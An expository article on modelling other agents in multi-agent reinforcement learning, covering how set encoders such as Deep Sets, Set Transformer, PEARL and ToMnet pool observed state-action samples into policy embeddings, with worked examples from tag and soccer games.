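# Modelling other agents from sets of observed state-action samples

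## The problem of predicting another agent from its behaviour

Agent modelling is the study of how one agent can predict another from the other's past behaviour. Much of the early work dealt with chess and similar games, so many researchers still call it opponent modelling, even when the other agent is a teammate. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) defines a model as a function from part of the interaction history to a prediction about the other agent, such as its next action, its goal or the kind of player it is. The agent that builds the model, here called the observer, mostly uses it to choose its own actions. The agent it predicts is called the modelled agent.

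### A game of tag

Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*, trained agents on a game of tag in which the tagger tries to close the distance and the runner tries to widen it. Neither player can see the other, so the tagger has to guess where the runner is hiding. The opponent changes from one game to the next, but some opponents have habits. If a runner always goes to the same spot, a tagger with records of that runner's earlier behaviour can go straight there.

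The usual mathematical description of such a situation is the Markov game. *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Littman, 1994) brought it from game theory into reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards by trial and error. A state $s$ describes the whole situation at one moment; in tag, it is where both players are. At every step, the observer chooses an action $a$ and the modelled agent simultaneously chooses an action $b$. A transition function $T(s' \mid s,a,b)$ gives the probability of each possible next state $s'$. The reward functions $R_1(s,a,b)$ and $R_2(s,a,b)$ give the rewards for that step to the observer and the modelled agent, respectively.

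Players often see only part of the state. What a player sees is its observation, which in tag omits the other player's position. In *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, an overview of multi-agent reinforcement learning, Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) note that an agent that cannot tell two states apart may act the same way in both, even where the best actions differ.

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Write $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the observer's policy and $\mu(b \mid s)$ for the modelled agent's. (Where an agent sees only an observation, the observation takes the place of $s$.) The return is the sum of an agent's rewards from some step onward, with later rewards counting for less:

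$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Littman suggests thinking of it as the probability that the game continues after the current move. The state value $V(s)$ is the return an agent can expect from state $s$, given the policies in play. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the return it can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy.

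For example, suppose that the tagger earns a reward of 1 for catching the runner, which ends the game, and that the runner hides in either the north or the south corner and stays there. Each corner is three steps from the tagger, and the corners are six steps from each other. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted reward is $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$ if the tagger finds the runner at the first attempt and $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$ if it tries the wrong corner first. Against a runner that picks north 70% of the time, going north has an action value of $0.7 \times 0.73 + 0.3 \times 0.39 \approx 0.63$, and going south about 0.49. A tagger that knows nothing about the runner's habits, and so treats both corners as equally likely, would expect 0.56 either way. Knowing the runner's habits therefore raises the tagger's expected discounted reward by about 0.07.

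What the tagger has to go on is a collection of state-action samples, each pairing a state (or observation) with the action the modelled agent took in it:

$$D = \{(s_1,b_1), (s_2,b_2), \dots, (s_n,b_n)\}$$

The observed state-action pairs don't include the agent's rewards or goals, or the weights of any network producing its actions. *Learning Policy Representations in Multiagent Systems* (Grover, Al-Shedivat et al., 2018) therefore treats each policy as a black box. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) starts from the same kind of data and generates small Python programs that could explain the observed pairs. It weights the programs by how well they fit and uses them to predict the next action.

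It is a substantial assumption that even this much data is available. A chess player sees every move the opponent makes, but Albrecht and Stone note that a soccer robot may have to infer a pass from how the ball and players moved. The hidden runner in tag is an even harder case, because someone has to supply records that the tagger could not have made during the game.

### What to predict

Given $D$, an observer might want any of three quantities, and the literature does not always keep them apart. The most obvious is the modelled agent's next action. Here the aim is a function $\hat\mu$ that takes in the samples and comes close to the true policy:

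$$\hat\mu(b \mid s, D) \approx \mu(b \mid s)$$

Each sample pairs a state with the action the agent took in it, so ordinary supervised learning can train a network to predict the agent's actions from states. This is called behavioural cloning.

One can also ask how good the situation is for the modelled agent itself. If $Q_2(s,a,b)$ is the return the runner can expect when the tagger does $a$ and the runner does $b$, it might seem enough to estimate that function. But the runner has to move without seeing the tagger's current move, so its rating of a hiding place depends on where it expects the tagger to go. *MA-UITD* (2026), which infers rewards from recorded social behaviour, makes this expectation explicit as a belief about the other agents' actions. With $\nu(a \mid s)$ for the runner's belief about the tagger, the value that bears on the runner's choice is

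$$Q_2(s,b) = \sum_a \nu(a \mid s)\, Q_2(s,a,b)$$

The samples contain neither $R_2$ nor $\nu$, so the observer has to infer the other agent's values from its choices. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) poses a single-agent version of this task, in which a predictor sees only states and actions and must produce the action-value function of an agent that is still learning.

The remaining quantity is the observer's value, meaning the return that the observer can expect against this particular agent. He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016), in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a recursion, which in the present notation becomes

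$$Q_1(s,a) = \sum_b \mu(b \mid s) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a,b)\Big[R_1(s,a,b) + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q_1(s',a')\Big]$$

From left to right, the equation averages over the modelled agent's possible actions, then over the possible next states, and adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of continuing. The 0.63 in the tag example is one such value. The best response to $\mu$ is the policy $\pi$ that maximises this value.

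The modelled agent's actions, its value and the observer's value are related, but one does not always determine another. Because $\mu$ appears in the formula for $Q_1$, an observer with a perfect model of the actions and of the rules of the game could calculate its own value. It could not generally recover the actions from that value. For example, two runners that reach the same corner by different routes may be worth exactly the same to a tagger who waits there, even though their actions differ at almost every step. If the modelled agent's beliefs about the observer are right, the two agents' values are equal in a team game with a shared reward, and one is the negative of the other in a game of pure conflict. In games between these extremes, the observer may learn little about one value from knowing the other.

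The most useful prediction target probably depends on the game. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) contrasts rock-paper-scissors, where the opponent's next move is the crucial thing to know, with chess, where strong play also requires some idea of the positions further ahead.

### Why the other agent is not just part of the environment

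A sceptic might ask why the observer needs a model at all. Ordinary reinforcement learning copes with wind and friction without modelling them as agents, and it could treat a runner in the same way. For a single opponent that never changes, this is right. He and colleagues show that a fixed policy simply folds into the transition function:

$$T(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b \mu(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s,a,b)$$

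Rewards fold in likewise, and what remains is a single-agent problem.

The problem arises when $\mu$ changes, because the folded $T$ changes with it. Littman demonstrated this in 1994 with a toy soccer game on a four-by-five grid. A standard learner that had trained against a randomly moving opponent won 99.4% of its games against that opponent. It won 26.1% against a simple hand-built player and none against a challenger trained specifically to beat it. Much of that last failure comes from the learning method, Q-learning, which looks for deterministic policies, and in this game every deterministic attack has a perfect defence. The fall to 26.1% is better evidence of the problem, because nobody had designed the hand-built player to exploit this learner.

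Littman's remedy was to prepare for the worst case. His minimax learner, which practised against a copy of itself, won 53.7% of its games against the hand-built player and 37.5% against its own challenger. But it finished games more slowly against the random player, completing about 7,200 in 100,000 steps, while the standard learner completed 11,300 with almost the same winning rate. A minimax player does not try to find out whether its opponent is weak. An observer with a model of its opponent can exploit a weak one and still change tactics against a stronger one.

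He et al. used a larger soccer grid and an opponent that either attacked or defended, with a goal worth one point. An agent trained only against the defender averaged 0.504 points a game against it and −0.272 against the attacker. An agent trained against a mixture of both, which treated the opponent as part of the world, scored 0.811 against the attacker. A version with a separate network for opponent features scored 0.875 against the attacker and about the same as the simpler agent against the defender. So averaging over opponents can work tolerably when there are only two kinds, and telling them apart brought a modest gain in this game.

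Opponents may also change during play. A team that is ahead may start to defend, and a learning opponent will keep changing, so older observations no longer describe the opponent's current behaviour.

### One model for each agent, or one for all

The simplest way to handle differences between opponents is to train a separate model for each, but this takes more data than is usually available. For example, researchers have adapted copies of Maia, a chess engine that imitates human moves instead of looking for the best ones, to individual players. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the adapted copies predicted a player's moves better than the general model only when that player had about 5,000 games on record, or about 1,000 hours of play. Fewer than 1% of players on Lichess, a large chess site, have that many games. With 1,000 games, the adapted copy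 was worse than the general model.

Relearning chess for every player is wasteful, because most of what predicts a person's next move is common to everyone of similar strength. Tang and colleagues therefore used one shared network and gave each player a separate short vector. After the network had learned from selected players with long records, 20 games from a new player raised its accuracy on that player's moves from 51.4% to 53.2%, a gain comparable to what had previously taken 5,000 games.

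Grover and colleagues had made the same argument for artificial agents. Learning a separate policy for each agent takes a lot of training and doesn't help predict an agent that was absent from it, while a single policy for all agents misses differences between them. As a compromise, they use a single network with an extra input, a vector called a policy embedding. The network computes this vector from a few episodes of an agent's behaviour, so it can also compute one for an agent that was absent from training. They call good performance on such agents strong generalisation.

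### Counting actions and choosing among types

Predicting an agent from its record is a much older idea than neural networks. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player counts how often the opponent has chosen each action, takes the frequencies as the opponent's policy, and plays the best response to them. Julia Robinson soon proved, in *An Iteration Method of Solving A Game*, that the procedure solves two-player zero-sum games. But it is a crude model of a particular opponent. If someone plays rock, paper, scissors in strict rotation, each action has a frequency of one third, so a player who relies on the counts will find nothing to exploit, though anyone who looked at the previous move could win every round. One can count separately for each recent history, but the tables grow quickly. Albrecht and Stone point out that $n$ past observations with $m$ possible values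 each require up to $m^n$ distributions, which is nearly ten million for ten observations with five possible values.

Type-based reasoning avoids most of the counting by starting from a list of complete candidate policies, or types. The observer gives each type $\theta$ a prior probability and updates it by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta \mid D) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \mu_\theta(b_i \mid s_i)$$

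Updating beliefs over a list of candidate types can identify an agent's type very quickly. If one type of runner goes north with probability 0.8 at every choice and another with probability 0.2, three moves north turn even odds into 64 to 1 in favour of the first. However, Albrecht and Stone warn that one cannot tell from the beliefs whether the true type is missing from the list, because the probabilities add up to one over the candidates whether or not any of them is right. A list without the true type may still be good enough. In a pursuit game that they describe, agents performed well without their partners' true types as long as the list included sufficiently similar ones.

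A policy embedding replaces both the table and the list, but it leaves open how the network that produces it should learn, and researchers hold four broad views on this. Some would train it to predict actions, since the samples already contain the correct answers and a good model of the policy can serve many purposes. Others would train it to predict values, because an observer ultimately needs to know what its own options are worth and can ignore differences in behaviour that don't affect this. Both approaches are compatible with a set encoder, a network that gives the same vector whatever the order of the samples. A third group prefers a trajectory encoder, which reads events in order and so can detect that an agent is learning or reacting. Finally, *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025) argues for building no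 separate model, because an agent with memory can learn to represent its partners when trained only on the reward for its task.

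## How a set of observations becomes one vector

A set encoder turns a collection of state-action samples into a policy embedding in three steps. A network $\phi$ converts each sample $(s_i,b_i)$ into a vector, taking one sample at a time and using the same weights for all of them. The pooling step adds or averages these vectors. A second network $\rho$ then converts the result into the embedding $z$:

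$$z = \rho\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi(s_i,b_i)\Big)$$

Researchers had pooled vectors this way before, but *Deep Sets* (Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues, 2017) gave the design its general form and usual name.

Suppose a tagger has three samples of a runner, who twice turned left at a fork and once stood still by a wall. If $\phi$ maps "fork, left" to $(0.8, 0.1)$ and "wall, stay" to $(0, 0.5)$, the three vectors add up to $(1.6, 0.7)$ in any order. The sum would still have two entries if a fourth sample were added, so $\rho$ always receives an input of the same size. Another network then makes a prediction from $z$ and the runner's current state. Training adjusts the weights of all these networks together to reduce the prediction error.

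An ordinary network has a fixed number of inputs and separate weights for each position, so it would have to learn from examples that order is irrelevant. Zaheer and colleagues trained Deep Sets and two recurrent networks, which read their inputs one after another, to add up sets of at most ten digits, then tested them on sets of up to 100. Deep Sets stayed far more accurate on the larger sets. The task favours its design, since the correct answer is itself a sum.

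Addition also lets the observer update the embedding with little computation. It can keep a running total, add the vector of each new sample, and subtract old ones if it suspects that the opponent has changed its behaviour.

### When the order carries no information

Pooling discards the order of events, which does no harm if the order holds no information about the policy. Suppose that the modelled agent's policy $\mu$ stays the same throughout and depends only on the state that the observer records. With $\pi$ for the observer's policy and $T$ for the transition function, as before, a trajectory $\tau$ has the probability

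$$P(\tau \mid \mu) = p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{n} \mu(b_t \mid s_t)\,\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\prod_{t=1}^{n-1} T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t,b_t)$$

To choose between two candidate policies $\mu$ and $\mu'$, the observer compares the probabilities of the same trajectory under each. The starting state, the observer's own actions and the environment's transitions contribute identical factors to both, so they cancel:

$$\frac{P(\tau \mid \mu)}{P(\tau \mid \mu')} = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{\mu(b_t \mid s_t)}{\mu'(b_t \mid s_t)} = \prod_{s,b}\left(\frac{\mu(b \mid s)}{\mu'(b \mid s)}\right)^{N(s,b)}$$

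Here $N(s,b)$ is the number of times the pair $(s,b)$ occurs. If one candidate runner turns left at the fork 80% of the time and another 50%, the record "left, left, right" has probability $0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.128$ under the first and $0.125$ under the second. "Right, left, left" has the same two probabilities. The evidence therefore depends only on the multiset of pairs, which records how often each pair occurs but not the order. This holds for any prior over policies, including the lists of types from the previous section.

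*Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar argument for an agent that must work out which of many tasks it is facing. The agent's samples also contain the next state and the reward, because the environment is the unknown in that problem and so the environment's terms do not cancel.

The argument fails if the modelled agent reacts to something the recorded state leaves out. For the rotating rock-paper-scissors player in the previous section, an unordered collection reveals the rule only if each sample's state includes the player's previous move. A set encoder can often still be used if one knows which part of the history matters and includes it in each sample. This is harder for agents that learn or have long memories.

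The cancellation also assumes that the observer has the whole trajectory. If the observer has only scattered samples, the states themselves are evidence about unrecorded actions. For example, a runner who is often observed in the north has probably been choosing to go there. A set encoder can still use this evidence if the samples are independent draws, but it has to consider where the agent was as well as what it did there.

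### How wide the vector has to be

Even when the order is dispensable, a sum might lose other information. The Deep Sets theorem says that it need not. Take sets whose elements come from a countable universe, one whose members can carry the labels 1, 2, 3 and so on. A function $f$ of such sets is independent of order if and only if suitable functions $\phi$ and $\rho$ exist for which

$$f(X) = \rho\Big(\sum_{x \in X}\phi(x)\Big)$$

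The proof encodes a set as a single number. If $c(x)$ is the label of element $x$, let $\phi(x) = 4^{-c(x)}$. The set containing elements 1 and 3 becomes $4^{-1} + 4^{-3}$, which is 0.101 in base 4, and the positions of the ones show which elements are present. $\rho$ can therefore recover the set and compute any function of it.

This code fails when elements repeat, as they often do in records of behaviour, because four copies of element 2 give the same sum as one copy of element 1. *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* (Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) fixes this for finite collections by labelling each element with a prime number and adding up the logarithms. The sum is then the logarithm of a product of primes, which has only one prime factorisation.

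Neither code is much use in a real network. With a large universe, $\rho$ would have to detect differences far smaller than any computer can represent, and a tiny change in its input would completely change its output. Neural networks with the usual activation functions compute continuous functions, for which small changes in the input cause small changes in the output. The size requirement is much stricter when $\phi$ and $\rho$ must be continuous. Wagstaff and colleagues proved that the summed vector then needs at least $n$ entries to represent every continuous, order-independent function of up to $n$ real numbers exactly, and that $n$ entries are enough.

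The case of two numbers is the easiest way to see why $n$ entries suffice. Their sum alone is ambiguous, because 2 and 3 have the same sum as 1 and 4. If $\phi(x) = (x, x^2)$, the summed vector is $(5, 13)$ for 2 and 3 and $(5, 17)$ for 1 and 4, and each vector fits only one pair. For $n$ numbers, $\phi$ includes powers up to $x^n$.

The proof that fewer entries can fail uses the maximum. Suppose $\rho$ could always recover the largest element from the sum. One could then subtract that element's vector, recover the next largest, and continue until the whole set was known. The sum would therefore give every set of $n$ numbers a different vector, which no continuous map can do with fewer than $n$ entries.

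For the maximum, the bound matters only if the answer must be exact. The formula $\frac{1}{a}\log\sum_i e^{a x_i}$ approximates the maximum using a single summed number and errs by at most $(\log n)/a$, which is 0.023 for ten elements and $a = 100$. But Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets*, found other functions for which the bound matters even for approximate answers. One such function sorts the numbers from largest to smallest and alternately adds and subtracts them. If the vector is even one entry too narrow, the worst-case error on this function is no better than that of always giving the same answer.

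State-action samples are usually vectors rather than single numbers, which makes the general guarantees worse. According to *Universal Representation of Permutation-Invariant Functions on Vectors and Tensors* (2023), known constructions for $n$ elements with $D$ features each need a width that grows like $n^D$, which is impractical even for small $D$. If a single continuous function gives different elements different scores, the required width falls to the order of $nD$, which is about as many numbers as the samples contain.

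An experiment in *Permutation-Invariant Set Autoencoders with Fixed-Size Embeddings for Multi-Agent Learning* (Kortvelesy, Morad and Prorok, 2023) suggests how quickly information is lost when the vector has fewer entries than the set has numbers. The network encoded sets of up to 16 random elements, each made of six numbers, into one vector and then reconstructed them. The correlation between the original and reconstructed numbers was 0.9999 when the vector had 96 entries, exactly enough for the largest sets, and 0.918 when it had 48.

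However, random numbers have no structure to exploit, and an observer rarely needs every detail of its record. In a 2019 paper, Wagstaff and colleagues trained networks to predict the median of a set. Widening the vector improved accuracy only up to a point, which rose roughly in line with the size of the set but stayed below it. The networks were estimating the median from the kind of data they had trained on, which takes less information than computing it exactly.

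Policy embeddings have the same advantage, often to a greater degree. With finitely many states and actions, the table of counts $N(s,b)$ has one entry per state-action pair, however long the record becomes. If the runners in a population differ only in how often they go north, it is enough to record how many times a runner had the choice and how many times it went north. So I read the width bound as a warning about unusual cases rather than a rule for choosing the size of $z$.

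### What averaging loses

Many encoders average the vectors instead of adding them, which can discard information about how many observations there were. The effect is easy to calculate for a simple kind of agent from *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced the agent-modelling network ToMnet. The agent moves on a grid and has five actions: up, down, left, right and stay. It ignores its surroundings and chooses each action with a fixed probability.

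The probabilities differ from agent to agent and come from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, which generates lists of probabilities that add up to one. Its parameter $\alpha$ controls how evenly the probability is spread over the actions. With $\alpha = 0.01$, almost every agent has one action that it chooses nearly all the time. With $\alpha = 3$, most agents use all five. After $n$ observations, of which $N(b)$ were action $b$, the best prediction is

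$$P(\text{next action} = b \mid D) = \frac{N(b) + \alpha}{n + 5\alpha}$$

In effect, the observer starts with $\alpha$ imaginary observations of each action. The table gives the predicted probability that the agent will go left.

| Population | Before any observation | After "left" once | After "left" five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 3$ | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| $\alpha = 0.01$ | 0.20 | 0.962 | 0.992 |

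The value of $\alpha$ describes the population, so a network can learn it from the training agents and store it in its weights. The counts are specific to each agent, so they have to reach the predictor through the embedding. If $\phi$ represents "left" by the vector $(1,0,0,0,0)$, the sum is $(1,0,0,0,0)$ after one observation of "left" and $(5,0,0,0,0)$ after five. The mean is $(1,0,0,0,0)$ in both cases, so no later network can use it to give the two different answers that the table requires.

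Losing the count matters most when agents act so randomly that one action is little help in predicting the next. Suppose half of the training records contain one observation and half contain five. With $\alpha = 3$, five lefts in a row are so rare that about 99% of the records with this mean contain a single observation. A well-trained network that averages will therefore predict a probability of about 0.25 for another left, whether it has seen one left or five, although the correct value after five is 0.40. With $\alpha = 0.01$, it will predict about 0.976, which is close to the correct value in both cases.

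Zaheer and colleagues show more generally that, for a broad family of statistical models with convenient priors, the prediction depends on the data only through a sum of features and the number of samples.

Averaging still has an advantage, because a mean stays in the same range as the record grows. A sum grows with the record, so a network trained on ten samples may receive inputs a hundred times larger when it gets a thousand. *GNN-VPA* (2024), a paper on networks that pool information over graphs, proposes dividing the sum by $\sqrt{n}$. If each $\phi(x)$ is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, as above, the entries of the result add up to $\sqrt{n}$, so the network can recover the count. Another option is to average and supply $n$ separately. Kortvelesy and colleagues add an encoding of the set's size to their summed vector. None of this is necessary if every record has the same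 length.

### Attention and Gaussian beliefs

Some samples are much more informative than others. A runner may take fifty steps along a corridor, where it has no real choice, and then make one choice at a fork. In a plain average, the fork has a weight of 1/51.

Attention pooling lets the network learn the weights. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Set Transformer*, compare each sample's vector with a learned "seed" vector to obtain a score $u_i$, and then take a weighted average of vectors $v_i$, which the network also computes from the samples:

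$$\bar v = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{u_j}}$$

If the fork scores 5 and each corridor step scores 0, the fork's weight rises from about 2% to 75%. A sum could in principle produce the same weighted average, because the average's numerator and denominator are both sums over samples, and $\rho$ could divide one by the other. Attention mainly makes such a weighting easier to learn.

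Lee and colleagues tested how well networks could output the largest number in a set. The mean absolute error was 2.13 with mean pooling, 1.90 with sum pooling and 0.21 for the Set Transformer, which learned to pick out the relevant element. A network that took the maximum of each entry had a slightly lower error of 0.14, because that operation exactly fits the task.

The Set Transformer also uses attention before pooling, so that each element's vector can depend on the others. In Deep Sets, $\phi$ processes each element separately, and any comparison between elements must happen in $\rho$. Lee and colleagues tested the effect of attention before pooling on the task of counting the different handwritten characters in a set of six to ten images. Without it, accuracy was 43.8% with mean pooling and only slightly higher, 45.7%, with attention pooling. Adding it raised accuracy to 56.6% with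 mean pooling and 60.4% with attention pooling.

For a fixed policy, the counts hold all the evidence, so comparing samples with each other adds no information that a sufficiently wide sum would lack. Comparisons may still help a network of limited size, but they require more computation, since full attention between samples takes time proportional to $n^2$. The benefit can also disappear when data are plentiful. On a task of recognising objects from 5,000 points on their surfaces, attention pooling was less accurate than mean pooling (86.3% against 89.3%).

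Attention, like the mean, loses the number of samples. Its weights add up to one, so repeating every sample five times leaves the result unchanged. Zhang and Xie (2019), in *Improving Attention Mechanism in Graph Neural Networks via Cardinality Preservation*, proved that attention pooling cannot distinguish collections that contain the same elements in the same proportions, whatever weights it learns. They propose either adding an ordinary sum to the weighted average or scaling the average according to the size of the collection. When the task was to decide whether a node in a graph belongs to a triangle, adding the sum raised accuracy from 78.4% to 91.3%.

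Lee and colleagues prove that their architecture can approximate any function of a set, but the proof replaces the normalised weights with another activation function so that attention can express a sum. Their experiments mostly use the normalised version. The same issue arises in language models. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) shows that attention without positional information gives "10" and "1100" the same representation, and *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about combining records from long texts.

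Rakelly and colleagues take a different approach in their algorithm PEARL. For each sample, the network produces a Gaussian belief about $z$, with a mean $m_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$. PEARL then multiplies the beliefs together. The product of Gaussians is another Gaussian, and for each entry of $z$ its variance and mean are

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}, \qquad m = \sigma^2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{m_i}{\sigma_i^2}$$

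This is sum pooling applied to two quantities, the precision $1/\sigma_i^2$ and the precision multiplied by the mean. Informative samples can have small variances, which gives them more weight, as in attention. Unlike the total attention weight, which is fixed, the total precision can grow as samples are added. If every sample has a variance of 1, the combined variance is 1 after one sample and 0.2 after five, so the embedding also encodes how much evidence there is.

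An explicit belief also lets an agent test its guesses. PEARL draws a value of $z$ from the current belief, acts for a whole episode as if that value were correct, and then updates the belief with what happened. An observer could do the same with an unfamiliar opponent. On six simulated control tasks, PEARL needed 20 to 100 times less training experience than earlier methods, though probably more because it reuses old data than because of how it pools observations. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes PEARL as a landmark that researchers still often use as a benchmark.

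The Gaussian form has two limitations. A Gaussian has a single peak, so it cannot represent the belief that a runner either always goes north or always goes south. Also, the combined variance depends only on the individual variances, so samples that contradict each other increase confidence just as much as samples that agree. If two samples each have a variance of 1, the combined variance is 0.5 whether their means are both 1 or are 1 and −1. This can be reasonable when $z$ stands for a tendency, because a runner seen going both ways probably does mix the two, but it is misleading when $z$ stands for one of a few distinct types.

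### The same policy seen in different states

All of these pooling methods share a further complication. As a record grows, the mean of the sample vectors settles towards

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(s_i,b_i) \;\to\; \sum_s d(s)\sum_b \mu(b \mid s)\,\phi(s,b)$$

where $d(s)$ is the share of the samples that come from state $s$. The mean therefore estimates the average of $\phi$ over the states that the agent visited, and it changes if $d$ changes, even when the policy does not.

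Suppose a runner always turns left at fork A and right at fork B. One record contains nine samples from A and one from B, while another contains five from each. If $\phi$ gives each state-action pair its own entry, the mean vector's entries for "A, left" and "B, right" are $(0.9, 0.1)$ in the first record and $(0.5, 0.5)$ in the second, even though the runner's policy is the same in both. Summing the vectors doesn't remove this difference, since the sum over $n$ samples is $n$ times the mean, and attention only changes the weights of the states.

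In *Orthogonal Uplift Learning with Permutation-Invariant Representations for Combinatorial Treatments*, Su, Gao and colleagues (2026) use the right-hand side of this formula directly to represent marketing policies, such as rules about which incentive to offer in which circumstances. They know each policy in full and can choose the weights $d(s)$, so they can give every policy the same weights. Two policies that act alike everywhere then get the same vector. An observer in a game has to use whatever states occur, which depend on where each episode starts, on the observed agent's policy, and on everyone else's behaviour, including the observer's. For example, a tagger who always guards the north will mostly collect samples of runners in the south.

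In the fork example, $\rho$ could undo the effect by dividing the count for each pair by the number of visits to that state. Both records would then give "always left at A, always right at B". This works only if the pooled vector keeps the counts for different states separate and both records cover those states. In a large or continuous environment, an agent may never visit the same state twice, and a vector with few entries has to merge many states into each one. If $\phi$ kept only the action, the runner with five samples from each fork would look the same as one that tossed a coin every time. One could also reweight the samples to imitate a common set of states, but this can't make up for a state missing from the record.

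Training can reduce the problem. Rabinowitz and colleagues, for example, generated a new gridworld for each prediction instead of reusing the ones in the agent's record. A network that has to predict behaviour in new gridworlds gains little from storing where the old samples came from. But removing all information about the visited states would be a mistake, because the agent partly chooses where it goes. The pooled vector mixes the states the agent sought out with those where the game happened to put it, and separating the two is difficult.

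## The case for training on the agent's actions

The most direct way to train a policy embedding $z$ is to use it to predict what the modelled agent will do in other states. This needs no record of rewards or knowledge of the agent's goals. Actions are also plentiful, since a 500-step wrestling match has only one result but 500 actions by each wrestler.

Supporters can also argue that this approach is general. The observer's value $Q_1$, the chance of winning, the expected length of the game and the best response all depend on the modelled agent only through its policy $\mu$. If a network can reproduce $\mu$ in every state from $z$, then $z$ contains everything about the agent that these quantities depend on. An embedding that captures the runner's policy would be useful to both the tagger and an agent that wants to help the runner, whereas one that predicts only the tagger's score might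 be no use to the helper.

The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the action the agent actually took. Suppose that, given everything the observer has seen, the correct probability of action $b$ is $p(b)$ and the network predicts $q(b)$. The expected loss is

$$-\sum_b p(b)\log q(b) = -\sum_b p(b)\log p(b) + \sum_b p(b)\log\frac{p(b)}{q(b)}$$

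The network does not affect the first term on the right. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero only if $q = p$. Training on many agents therefore pushes the network towards the Bayesian prediction, which averages over all the policies that might have produced the samples, weighting each by its probability. The training population supplies the prior, so nobody has to write one down.

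All this assumes that the observer can see the actions. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026), which trains agents to defend computer networks, notes that most early methods need the opponent's trajectories during play, but a network's defenders see only what happens on their own side.

### How ToMnet divides the work

ToMnet, the system that Rabinowitz and colleagues built in 2018, takes its name from "theory of mind", the psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others. It has three parts. A character network $f$ processes each of the agent's past episodes $\tau_j$ and adds up the results. A mental-state network $g$ processes the current episode so far, $\tau_{<t}$, and a prediction network combines both vectors with the current state:

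$$z = \sum_{j=1}^{m} f(\tau_j), \qquad h_t = g(\tau_{<t},\, z), \qquad \hat\mu(b \mid s_t, z, h_t)$$

The vector $z$ describes the agent's lasting traits, such as which objects it likes, while $h_t$ describes what may change within an episode, such as what the agent has already seen.

The sum runs over episodes rather than single samples. When the past episodes are full trajectories, a recurrent network inside $f$ processes the steps of each one in order. ToMnet therefore uses the order of events within an episode but ignores the order of the episodes. This suits agents whose memory lasts for one episode and is then reset, as Rabinowitz and colleagues assume. *ToMCAT* (2025) extended the three-part design to teams and predicts each teammate's next action and personal profile.

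### Random agents and the best possible prediction

The random agents from the previous section, which ignore their surroundings, make a good first test because one can calculate the best possible prediction. For each value of $\alpha$, Rabinowitz and colleagues generated 1,000 agents and trained a separate ToMnet. Each network received between 0 and 10 past episodes of an agent, each cut down to a single state-action pair, and predicted the agent's first action in a new gridworld. The predictions closely followed the Bayesian formula after zero, one or five observations. The network also placed agents with different favourite actions in different directions in its two-dimensional embedding space.

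The network learns the right predictions for its training population, and these can be badly wrong for another. Suppose an observer fitted to the near-deterministic agents of $\alpha = 0.01$ sees an agent from the $\alpha = 3$ population go left once. The observer gives another left a probability of 0.962, although the correct figure is 0.25. Its expected loss on the next action is 3.50, compared with 1.60 for an observer fitted to $\alpha = 3$ and 1.61 for one that gives all five actions equal probability. The opposite mistake increases the loss by less. An observer fitted to $\alpha = 3$ has an expected loss of 1.40 on a near-deterministic agent, instead of 0.21. The trained ToMnets likewise predicted best on the population they had trained on.

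A broader training population reduces this problem. If both kinds of agent are equally common, the odds are about 4 to 1 that an agent that goes left twice in a row is the near-deterministic kind, and about 100 to 1 if it goes left five times in a row. If its second action differs from its first, the odds are about 20 to 1 that it is the other kind. A ToMnet trained on a mixture of the two populations learned to adjust its predictions in this way.

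However, this experiment provides little evidence about the choice of pooling. For the random agents, Rabinowitz and colleagues passed the samples through a recurrent network instead of adding them up, and report similar results with a wide range of architectures.

### From actions to goals

Agents in a second population had goals: each gridworld contained four objects, and each agent strongly preferred one of them. The agents knew the whole map and planned the best route, given a penalty of 0.01 per move. ToMnet again received single state-action pairs from up to ten past gridworlds, and this time it added up their vectors.

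More observations led to better predictions, but ToMnet did better than chance even without any. It had learned, for example, that agents move out of corners and that an agent with only one reachable object will take it. With a two-dimensional embedding, agents that preferred the same object formed visible groups, even when the network's only task was to predict the next action. This is probably the paper's best support for the claim of generality, since the network received no data about rewards.

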